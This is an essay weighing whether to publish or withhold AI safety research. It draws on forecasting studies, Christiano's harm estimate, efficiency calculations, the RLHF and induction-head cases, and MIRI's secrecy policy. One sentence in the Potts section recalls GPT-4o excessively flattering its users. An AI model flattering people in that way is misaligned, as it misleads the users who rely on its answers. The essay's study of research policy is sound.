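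Hendrycks was mostly discussing which research to do, not whether to release work that already exists. He also doesn't think every conceivable harm justifies secrecy. He points out that any public discussion of catastrophic risk might attract investment to AI, but he doesn't consider that a reason to keep safety research to a select few.

### How well do experts predict what research will do?

A reviewer has to predict whether a method will work elsewhere, whether other people will notice it, and how much it will change what they do. Recent studies have tested parts of this task, but they used ordinary AI research and did not ask anyone to estimate how much a result would speed up capabilities.

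In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 natural language processing researchers compared 45 pairs of ideas on topics such as alignment, reasoning and efficient language models. For each pair, five people with relevant backgrounds predicted which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Using only the most accurate person on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised accuracy only to 60%.

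The test used so few pairs that it might have missed a modest skill among the experts. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence of shared judgement, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts were also often misled when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one. A release reviewer could similarly assume that a sophisticated paper is a powerful one.

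Wen and colleagues trained a language model on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, and it did better on the same pairs, scoring 64.4%. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), still describes such outcomes as very hard to predict.

Asking experts to choose between two ideas can't show whether they are too optimistic in general. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) comes closer to testing Millidge's claim that untested ideas look better than they are. In the study, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either a human expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand on a ten-point scale, and reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects. The table gives the average scores.

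| Source of idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the experiments | Overall score before | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (19 ideas) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Language model (24 ideas) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers greatly overrated the language model's ideas, but overrated the human ideas only a little overall and not at all on effectiveness. The early scores were mostly poor guides to how individual projects turned out. So reviewers may have little idea which human proposals will succeed, even if they don't overrate them on average. This weakens the general form of Millidge's claim. However, he was describing people who had reason to think ideas were dangerous or to keep them secret, and the people in the study had no such reason.

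Authors are much too optimistic about how others will receive their work. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference. The researchers told them that the conference had recently accepted about 21% of submissions, but their median estimate of their own paper's chances was 70%. The conference accepted about 26% that year. Authors invited to review for the conference were better calibrated than the others, which fits Nanda's view that newcomers judge their work less well.

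Authors are better at comparing their own papers with one another. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank them, then counted citations over the following 16 months. Authors' top-ranked papers averaged 20 citations, twice as many as their lowest-ranked ones. Seventeen of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations were at least one author's first choice, compared with at most about half of all papers in the sample.

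The conference reviewers' scores predicted citations less well than authors' rankings of their own papers. Among accepted papers, those that authors ranked highest averaged 27 citations and those they ranked lowest averaged 14. When Su and colleagues sorted the papers by reviewers' final scores instead, the averages were 26 and 18, a difference that could be due to chance. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but reviewers scored it below the same authors' other submissions. Authors may promote the paper they like best, which would raise its citations. Citations also measure attention, so a paper could collect hundreds without making any model more powerful.

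### Authors, inside reviewers and outside reviewers

The evidence shows that authors have an inflated view of their own work. That could make them overestimate both the harm and the good of publishing, so their incentives probably determine which way they err. Most established researchers gain from publishing, so they are more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it. Newcomers to alignment seem more likely to exaggerate it, judging by the testimony of Nanda and of the author who accepted his criticism, because they worry about harm and have had little chance to learn how rarely a first paper matters. An author's ranking of her own results may still help a reviewer, since she seems to know which ones other people will take up, even if she can't say how much difference they will make.

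Internal reviewers at organisations that do only safety research probably tend to overestimate the danger. They may judge ideas before anyone has tested them and rarely learn that a withheld result was harmless. The person from MIRI described this kind of mistake, but the claim rests on a plausible mechanism and a few recollections. It also may not be true of AI companies, where reviewers work beside people who want better models. In the discussion of interpretability, one participant suspected that researchers at Anthropic felt some pressure to produce work that excited colleagues working on capabilities, while another thought the interpretability team was almost completely free to choose its research.

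The studies give better evidence that outside reviewers are inconsistent than that they are biased in either direction. Besides the seven ethics boards that disagreed about one trial, Su and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which a second set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the papers that the first set accepted. Outside reviewers have less to gain from publication than authors do, but they also know less about the work. If one objection is enough to block release, a single reviewer's overestimate will keep a harmless paper secret, even if reviewers' estimates are right on average.

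## How much has published safety research sped up capabilities?

Nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because safety researchers publish their work. Paul Christiano made a rough estimate in 2023 and concluded that the harm was probably about 1% of the good that safety research does. The histories of particular papers are mostly consistent with a small effect. The main exception may be a training method that Christiano helped develop, and people still disagree about how much difference it made.

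### Christiano's estimate

Christiano gave his estimate in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, an essay in which Conjecture argued that alignment researchers should need overwhelming evidence before they deliberately speed up AI. He multiplied three numbers:

- **A** is the number of people working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster) as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the field.
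- **B** is how much those people speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects when choosing safety projects, compared with how much they would speed them up by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- **C** is how bad a month of faster capabilities progress is, compared with how good a month of faster safety research is. He guessed 10.

Suppose the safety field works for 100 months. If A and B are both 10%, its side effects add 1% to capabilities research, putting it about one month ahead. Since C is 10, that month does as much harm as ten months of safety research do good, so the harm is 10% of the benefit. If A is 1% instead, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

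Christiano thought even this was too high, because it treats capabilities research as the only thing that brings powerful AI closer. Cheaper computing, experience with products and newly trained engineers also do, and he put research at less than 30% of the total. That reduces the range to 0.3% to 3%, and his own estimate was about 1%. He also guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics to avoid side effects would set safety researchers back at least two to four times as much as doing 30% less of everything, partly because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

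These inputs are all guesses. Christiano thought the main disagreement was about B. He thought other people in the safety community put B near 100%, and closer to 1,000% for good alignment work. The table shows the harm as a share of the benefit for each value of B, with C at 10. The first column uses Charlie Steiner's rough count of 300 alignment researchers among 300,000 people working on AI.

| | A = 0.1% | A = 1% | A = 10% |
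|---|---|---|---|
| B = 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| B = 100% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| B = 1,000% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

If B is 100%, safety research does as much harm as good. For B to be higher, researchers would have to advance capabilities more by accident than they could on purpose. That is possible if they have rare insights that they would never have reached by working on capabilities. The MIRI staff who feared that their colleagues' way of thinking would reach OpenAI seem to have believed something like this, but it is a strong claim about a whole field. Christiano suspected that many critics doubt that the safety work makes anything safer. In that case, he said, their main objection should be that the work doesn't help.

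Christiano's inputs described 2023, and some have probably changed. AI systems now do part of the research in both fields, so a count of people no longer measures effort well. If the companies building stronger AI can run far more of these systems than safety groups can, A is smaller than an estimate based on headcount. B may have risen, because some safety researchers want to improve AI systems' conceptual reasoning so that they can help with alignment, and such systems would probably help with capabilities research too. AI agents also make it easier for a company to test an idea from a safety paper, although they make it more likely that the company would have found the idea anyway. Christiano expected C to rise as the wider world began to prepare for powerful AI, because acceleration would then cut short more useful work. If C is now 30, every figure in the table triples.

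He was also asking which projects safety researchers should choose, whereas a release reviewer has to decide about one finished paper. From a low average across the field, the reviewer can infer that most papers are probably fine to publish, but not whether the paper in front of her is one of them.

### What a cheaper training run is worth in days

If a paper makes training more efficient, a reviewer can calculate how long the field would take to achieve the same gain at its usual pace. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers find methods that need less computing power to train a model to a given level. If it grows by a factor of r each year, the field needs ln(1 + g) / ln(r) years to achieve a fractional gain of g, because the yearly gains multiply.

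If training efficiency triples every year, a published result that makes training 5% more efficient equals ln(1.05) / ln(3) of a year's progress, or about 16 days. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it equals about 10 days. In the invented example where a third of a network does almost nothing, removing that third might make training 1.5 times as efficient, which would equal about four and a half months of progress at the threefold rate.

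Nobody knows very well how fast language models are becoming more efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that their efficiency grew 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at about sixfold a year, with a range from one to 50.

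Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability rises with computing power when the training method stays the same. On average, multiplying computing power by about 2.7 added 0.168 points to a model's score. Among the most capable models, better methods added about 0.297 points a year, as much as multiplying computing power by about six (e^(0.297/0.168)).

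The range is wide because each family had only four models and the families gave different rates. The Llama 2 models implied a factor of four a year, and the Llama 3.1 models implied a factor of 20. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods at each date, their central estimate was a factor of nine a year, with a range from three to 40.

Even the 16-day figure probably overstates how much sooner powerful AI arrives. It is calculated as if the field could make up for the missing result only by finding better methods, but companies also buy more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models have grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. If both kinds of growth continue, the field makes up for the missing result in less than 16 days, as the last column shows.

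| Yearly growth in efficiency | Value of a 5% gain, counting better methods only | Value if computing budgets also grow 4.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (no progress) | No finite answer | 13 days |
| 3x | 16 days | 7 days |
| 6x | 10 days | 6 days |
| 9x | 8 days | 5 days |
| 50x | 5 days | 3 days |

A gain may also shrink when developers combine it with others. Gundlach and colleagues tested a series of improvements one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. A published technique that saves 5% when tested alone may therefore save a large company less, because the company already uses other improvements with some of the same effects.

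The figures are also an upper bound if another group would soon have found the same result. Suppose a safety paper reports a saving in 2026 that other engineers would have found in 2027, and powerful AI arrives in 2029. Everyone would have had the saving by 2029 anyway, so the paper brought powerful AI closer only to the extent that those engineers used the extra time for other useful work, or that the early saving attracted more investment.

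Bringing powerful AI forward by even a few days can matter. If C is 10, as Christiano guessed, then a paper that brought it forward by a week would have to speed up the whole safety field by ten weeks to make up for it, and few papers do that. But most safety papers, such as one presenting a test for deception, don't make training cheaper.

### Induction heads and the search for a new architecture

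The example that most worried interpretability researchers concerns induction heads. These are parts of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. When a word reappears in a text, an induction head finds the earlier appearance and predicts that whatever followed the word then will follow it again. Anthropic researchers described them in a 2022 paper on how language models learn from examples in their input.

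In December 2022, another group proposed a network design called H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos". A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare every word in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. H3 instead uses a state space model, which keeps a running summary of what it has read and needs less computation for long texts. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, points out that H3's designers credited Anthropic's paper. They used its account of induction heads to sketch how a small attention model could solve a memory task, in which the model sees pairs of items and later recalls one item's partner. Hyena's designers, who built on H3, thanked interpretability researchers for inspiring their work.

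The post's author doubted these two papers would shorten the time to powerful AI by much, because the design seemed unlikely to become the best available. The author still took the case as evidence that understanding networks helps people improve them, and called such side effects a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. But the author also thought keeping it private would have major drawbacks, and ended up unsure whether publishing was worth the risk.

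When H3 was new, one commenter replied that other authors had credited interpretability for earlier improvements, but that, as far as the commenter knew, none of those had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew larger. This line of work has continued since then. Mamba, a later state space model, builds partly on H3, and AI21 has combined Mamba with attention in its Jamba models.

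It is much harder to say how much of that Anthropic's paper caused. Research on H3's kind of network began with HiPPO, a project that gave H3 its name and came out before the induction heads paper. The group was already trying to replace attention, and the interpretability work gave it a clearer idea of what a replacement would have to do. Without that work, the group might have noticed the weakness a few months later by testing its models on ordinary text.

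Another commenter on the case study thought it unfair to dismiss the danger just because few capability gains had lasted, since interpretability had produced few alignment gains either. This commenter believed that far more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment, but nobody in the discussion counted them. Others mentioned methods for steering a model's answers and editing its stored facts, which also grew out of interpretability.

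### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most important case because AI companies adopted it widely. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF as alignment research between 2017 and 2020. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses RLHF as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

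In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work while granting that RLHF research isn't automatically good for the world. He argued that companies could get nearly the same benefit by training a model to imitate good answers and adding some cruder fixes. He thought RLHF would matter more over time but also become more obvious, so someone else would have developed it. He expected side effects from safety research to be a small part of total progress, since few people do such research and they aren't trying to speed anything up. He also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated existing models for longer, and progress would have come more suddenly once they realised their mistake.

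A commenter on the post found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the commenter thought differed from the older GPT-3 almost only in its use of RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and credited most of that to RLHF. Another participant thought RLHF would probably have been developed anyway. John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning, so this participant thought he would have done the same thing or something equally good.

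In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture replied that research is less efficient than Christiano assumed. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious in hindsight could have waited years. Conjecture also warned that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused one, and it saw no real difference between revealing what existing models can do and making AI more capable. In the comments, though, Conjecture said it worried most about people who speed up AI on purpose and justify this as good for alignment. Christiano agreed that this was a much bigger issue than the side effects of safety research.

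The two sides also disagreed about what happens after an early advance. Christiano thought that if AI looked a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because investment, computing and training people all take time. If a year close to the arrival of powerful AI is twice as valuable for safety as a year now, the half-year regained through slower progress later makes up for the year lost now. Someone from the research group AI Impacts offered preliminary evidence against this slowdown. The group had seen no sign in data on AI and other technologies that a large advance slowed later progress, but its data were limited and it had done no rigorous statistics.

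Nobody has shown how much later a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT would have appeared without the early research on RLHF. If the answer is six months, RLHF brought forward the rush of investment that followed by at most about that long. Christiano's halving would then mean powerful AI arriving up to about three months earlier. The saving in the earlier example was worth days, so RLHF could outweigh a great many ordinary safety papers even if its critics exaggerate.

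A release review might not have prevented much of this effect. OpenAI employed some of the researchers who developed RLHF, so it could have used the method to build ChatGPT even if nobody had published a paper. Secrecy would mainly have delayed its competitors. Christiano also blamed the excitement on OpenAI's decision to let anyone use ChatGPT for free, and noted that Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier without attracting much attention.

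### Studies that led to better designs

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who works in the field, argues that interpretability has improved AI many times. He was answering people who think it has produced nothing useful, but his examples also support those who worry about publishing such research.

Several of Potts's examples involve transformers. Researchers studying attention found that models direct a lot of it to a few words that carry little meaning, and that a few of the numbers inside a model grow far larger than the rest. Potts says this sustained study led to many fundamental improvements. Other researchers examined how transformers track word order, found the limits of the early methods, and developed replacements that helped models handle much longer texts. Researchers also discovered that image models improve when given "register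 tokens", extra inputs where the network can store information.

His oldest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network relied on and used it to find a classifier that beat earlier ones on the ImageNet test. Dan Hendrycks had said he couldn't name a case where interpretability made a leading model more accurate. This appears to be one, although it predates most of today's safety research.

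Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal studies by engineers who wanted better models, and most of the work on attention and word order was of that kind. That work shows that understanding a network can help people improve it, but not that safety researchers caused the improvements. The gains in training efficiency also look modest. In the small transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested, newer ways of encoding word order improved efficiency only slightly, and most single changes improved it less than twofold. However, they measured the computing power needed for training, so they would have missed much of the benefit of handling longer texts.

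In August 2025, Potts still wanted interpretability researchers to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models. He mentioned better steering of language models as one recent success. Neel Nanda had earlier suggested combining interpretability with RLHF, which he expected to help both alignment and capabilities. If developers come to rely on interpretability during training, the link between safety research and capabilities will be more direct than it was for H3, because the same tool will serve both.

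Potts was less positive about safety. He thought interpretability had not come close to making AI safe, and that most safety gains had come from testing how models behave, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability to find or fix the problem. If Potts is right, interpretability had produced a few capability gains and even fewer safety gains by 2025, so a reviewer can't assume that its safety benefits are large just because its capability gains are small.

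Calling research "safety" doesn't settle what it improves, either. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested dozens of chat models on common safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of them correlated strongly with the models' general capabilities and training compute. A researcher could therefore appear to make progress on safety just by building a stronger model. For work of that kind, B is close to 100%. But a benchmark can be unrelated to capability and still be a poor measure of safety.

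The results cover benchmarks and models from 2024, and a correlation across models doesn't show that publishing a safety method speeds up AI development. A reviewer can apply the idea more simply by asking whether a paper's method would still improve the safety score if the model didn't become more capable.

### Do early gains compound?

Conjecture argued that a small advance can have large effects later because progress builds on itself. Its essay included a graph meant to show that a slight rise early in an exponential curve leads to dangerous AI much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that the rise in the graph was large, equivalent to skipping a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

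Conjecture answered with the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment. If that sum grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. This is true, but the rest of the field's investment grows as well. If the field already has $20 billion, also growing at 20% a year, the discovery raises the total to $22 billion, which puts the field about six months ahead. After ten years the field has $136 billion instead of $124 billion. The gap has grown from $2 billion to about $12 billion, but without the discovery the field would still reach $136 billion about six months later.

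If capabilities grow exponentially, then dC/dt = kC, where C is the level of capability and k is the growth rate. Raising C by a fraction g brings every later milestone forward by ln(1 + g) / k. A result that moves the field ahead by 16 days today would therefore also bring a milestone ten years away forward by 16 days. Shah concluded that a researcher only needs to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

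Shah's rule also holds if growth is faster than exponential, as long as the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is. A jump then moves the field to a later point on the same curve, and everything after that comes sooner by the same amount of time. One commenter had suggested that compounding might matter under such growth, which could occur if AI systems increasingly do the research. Faster growth would change how many days a given gain saves, because a 5% gain is worth more days when progress is slow than when it is fast.

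Conjecture's argument is stronger if an advance also changes the growth rate. Conjecture pointed out that impressive models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more research. This plausibly happened with ChatGPT but not with a technical report on induction heads. The size of the effect depends on how many people outside the field notice the result, which a table of efficiency gains can't show.

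### Is useful interpretability always useful for capabilities?

Lucius, an interpretability researcher who joined the 2023 discussion of publication under his first name, thought it proved very little that interpretability had not improved capabilities. The field was still bad at explaining networks, which was also why it had not helped much with alignment. He expected capabilities and alignment to improve roughly in proportion to how well people understand networks. He thought that understanding a network well enough to write its program by hand would also lead to large advances in capabilities. He doubted that researchers could tell in advance which insights would help alignment more than capabilities.

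This is a good reason not to extrapolate from past cases, but it doesn't show that publication will do more harm than good. If the benefits to alignment and capabilities both grow tenfold, Christiano's estimate of the harm as a share of the benefit stays the same. Lucius would need a reason to think that the benefits to capabilities will grow faster.

Published safety research may speed up capabilities because capabilities are easier to improve, so people will find those uses first. But a participant in the discussion of the H3 case pointed out that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable because there are so few. The participant did not claim to know which effect is larger in practice.

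Some interpretability work may also be easier to separate from capabilities work than Lucius thought. Stephen Casper, another participant in the publication discussion, said that many methods for making networks easier to understand make them perform worse. A commenter on the H3 case recommended studying a model's values instead of trying to understand the whole network, because the findings would mostly be useful for alignment. The objection was that such narrow projects can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

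### A few results may cause most of the harm

Averages can mislead if a handful of papers account for most of the acceleration. General AI research seems to follow this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold improvement in training efficiency and traced most of it to two changes. Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with an early form of the transformer accounted for a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data accounted for a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the gains multiply.

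The transformer's benefit also grew with the size of the training run. In experiments, it was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the advantage would be 77 times at the larger computing budgets of 2017. A small safety group that tests a new design on small models could therefore greatly underestimate how much a large company would gain from it. Most of the other changes tested in the experiments gave about the same benefit at every size. The overall reconstruction is uncertain because the researchers' largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they had to extrapolate from there to the models of 2023.

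Neither of the two big changes came from safety research, and nobody has shown that safety papers have the same uneven pattern. If they do, a reviewer can't learn much from her own record. Suppose one safety paper in 100 causes serious acceleration. A reviewer who releases 30 papers has a 74% chance of seeing no serious acceleration, and might conclude that there is no danger.

Even well-informed people can fail to recognise an important idea. In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the 2023 debate, Conjecture claimed that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had discovered this technique years before it became widely known, and thought the delay had slowed progress drastically. Christiano thought the technique had spread once models were good enough to use it, and that the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would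 arrive. He also thought that training models to reason this way had not yet brought any significant gain.

Training models to reason before they answer has since become very important. Ho and colleagues found that every model that raised the frontier of capability after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They also found that progress at the frontier became almost twice as fast from about April 2024. However, this acceleration began several months before reasoning models appeared, and in simulations their method often detected accelerations that weren't there. Christiano may still have been right about the delay, since the earlier models might have been too weak to benefit. But anyone who judged the idea by its visible effects in early 2023 would have badly underestimated it.

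However, an uneven distribution of harm doesn't justify withholding large numbers of papers. Suppose 100 safety papers each do one unit of good and, as in Christiano's higher estimate, together do a tenth as much harm as good, or ten units. Suppose also that five of the papers cause all the harm. A reviewer who withholds only those five prevents ten units of harm and gives up five units of good. If she has to withhold 30 papers to catch the five, she gives up 30 units of good to prevent the same harm. With these numbers, withholding more than ten papers does more harm than good, even if she catches every dangerous one. The limit would be somewhat higher if the withheld papers were still useful inside the organisation. If the papers did as much harm as good, the total harm would be 100 units, and the reviewer could justify withholding far more of them.

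## What is lost in feedback and progress when safety work is withheld?

When a reviewer withholds a useful safety paper, other researchers can't correct it, build on it or avoid repeating it. Suppose a team invents a test for deception that works on its own models. If the team publishes the test, someone might try it on a different model and discover that it only detects a certain turn of phrase. Another group might fix that fault, and a third might drop its plan to develop the same test. If the team keeps the test internal, it may go on relying on a faulty tool while the third group spends six months duplicating it. When the withheld work is software, the field also loses bug reports and improvements from its users.

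A small circle of colleagues, like the one James Payor recommends, can replace some of the lost feedback. Twenty good readers may well catch a mistake, but they can't stop a stranger who doesn't know the work exists from repeating it.

### MIRI's decision to keep results internal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected most of these losses when it chose secrecy. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced a policy of nondisclosure by default, under which MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit. He predicted that MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and outside researchers, speed up others' work less, and find it harder to recruit and raise money. He also warned that releasing results later would give others less time to build on them and make duplicated work more likely. He called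 the costs substantial but still expected the policy to make MIRI's research faster overall.

That expectation depended on the kind of research MIRI was doing, which Soares called "deconfusion". Deconfusion means making a vague idea precise enough to reason about. For example, people talk about aiming an AI system at a task, but Soares thought nobody could yet say exactly what that meant.

Soares used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell whether MIRI's insights would speed up AI. They might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the error might be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and in that case he thought MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible. Or they might be like probability theory, which was central to how researchers developed machine learning, even though an engineer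 can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Publishing insights of that kind might do harm. It could take years to find out which kind MIRI had, and Soares concluded that it should be prepared for very long delays.

He also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers knew that an alignment idea might have dangerous uses, and many of them avoided new ideas that they hadn't yet checked for danger. At retreats where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private, researchers said they thought more freely and discussed a wider range of ideas. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues an idea first and worry about its dangers later, before any wider release.

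Finally, Soares doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the theory into a few equations. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares often found that people who had read MIRI's papers misunderstood the purpose of the research.

According to the argument about free thinking, secrecy is a source of progress. The evidence is researchers' reports about themselves, and secrecy freed their thinking only because they were afraid of their own ideas. If they overestimated the danger, a more accurate estimate would also have freed their thinking, without cutting them off from outside criticism.

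### How the policy worked in practice

MIRI's policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who joined after the change, kept his work public by default, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced his overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. One defender of the policy said that researchers should be able to publish without much bureaucracy if everyone on their research programme thought it should obviously be public. This person saw the policy as protecting researchers from pressure to publish before they were ready.

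A former researcher remembered a stricter rule, that colleagues should not ask each other what they were working on. The researcher argued that it concealed only who had joined a secret project, which would be of almost no use to someone building AI. Defenders of the rule pointed out that military contractors routinely work this way. Someone else suggested that researchers might have found it easier to say nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to say, but the former researcher replied that the rule was compulsory. These are recollections from a heated discussion, and they don't establish how common the practice was or how long it lasted.

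By the end of 2020, MIRI had reported less concrete progress on its private research than it expected and scaled the work back. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Its aim was to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train today's networks. Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort, and he wasn't sure why it had failed.

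Most new research directions fail, so the failure of MIRI's private research is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. But others can learn from a failure if they know what was tried. Outsiders learned that MIRI had lost hope in its approach, which might discourage someone from trying a similar one. Without seeing the private work, they couldn't judge whether the idea was wrong or whether a different team might have made it succeed.

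### Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team of mostly inexperienced researchers whom Soares advised. He described the year in a public conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). He was the source of the earlier account of staff who feared that MIRI's way of thinking might spread to OpenAI. He said the team had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security).

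The project had what Kwa called an "info bubble". The team could share its own ideas as it saw fit, but needed Soares's approval to share anything he had told them. In practice, nobody could separate the two, because the project was meant to absorb Soares's way of thinking and almost every idea drew on his in some way. Before sharing anything, the team would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which, and this discouraged them from sharing at all.

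The team may also have followed a stricter rule than Soares intended. He later said that his agreement was with Vivek Hebbar, the researcher he had set up the project around, and that it left privacy decisions to Hebbar's judgement. He suspected that the rest of the team hadn't understood this. Kwa then clarified that Soares had demanded approval in only a couple of cases, but that the team had preferred to ask him.

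Soares also kept most of his specific ideas from the project's own team because they were close to capabilities insights. He thought good researchers could manage without them, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa thought full access to the ideas would have made success more likely, though not certain.

The clearest loss was early criticism. Near the end of the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect easy discoveries. Kwa had also hoped that Soares understood dangers that everyone else in alignment was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center, another research group, was already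 thinking about them.

Kwa later estimated the danger. He guessed a 15% chance that the team's way of thinking was useful for building AI. If it was, he guessed a 15% chance that it would spread even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a danger of about 2% to 8%. While he was at MIRI, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would triple the danger. He stressed that every number was very rough, and that it is hard to tell a 10% chance of such an event from a 1% chance.

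Even the lower figures might justify secrecy if the project was unlikely to achieve anything, which Kwa said the team had feared. If the chance of success was low and the chance of helping capabilities was fixed, sharing could easily do more harm than good. But the same reasoning also raises doubts about running the project at all, and outside criticism was the easiest way to find out whether it deserved to continue.

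Kwa blamed the disappointing year partly on secrecy, but also on the team's inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Soares met the team for about four hours a day during one week in six, so feedback would have been slow whatever the rules on secrecy. Kwa suggested instead working in public until a project started to produce impressive results and then going private, since he thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once.

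### Would anyone have checked MIRI's work?

MIRI might not have received much more criticism if it had kept publishing. In an online discussion of the policy, one defender argued that outsiders had done hardly any more checking while MIRI published its work. Most of academia and industry took no interest. A few people, including Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, did engage with the research, but they mainly responded that they didn't see why it would work. The defender doubted that they would have gone on to prove that the later, private research was bound to fail.

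This is a good reply to anyone who expects many experts to correct MIRI's mistakes, but it assumes that criticism has to refute an idea to be useful. If two able researchers can't see why a project would succeed, its leaders have a reason to explain it better or look for an early test. Shlegeris doesn't seem to have refuted anything, yet one conversation with him changed Kwa's mind. Participants in the discussion also remembered outside judgement changing in MIRI's favour. They recalled that the funder Open Philanthropy had a poor opinion of MIRI's research until it saw the paper on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

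MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, while continuing some research. It changed its priorities in 2023 and set out the new strategy in early 2024. It said it made the change because it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and because the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger of extinction.

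Neither reason involves secrecy. MIRI was as pessimistic about open research elsewhere as about its own, so the change can't show that publishing would have saved its projects. One critic of the new strategy estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the core problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If that is right, the field needed people with different assumptions to examine the work, and a trusted circle is least likely to include them.

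### Insights and tools

Soares thought that confusion about alignment would clear up when a small group had the right thoughts in the right order. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn believes this view leads people to underestimate how much is lost through secrecy, at least in interpretability. If a single insight will solve the problem, a closed group can look for it without losing much. But interpretability also produces tools for inspecting and steering networks, and 1a3orn argues that a technology becomes good because people use it.

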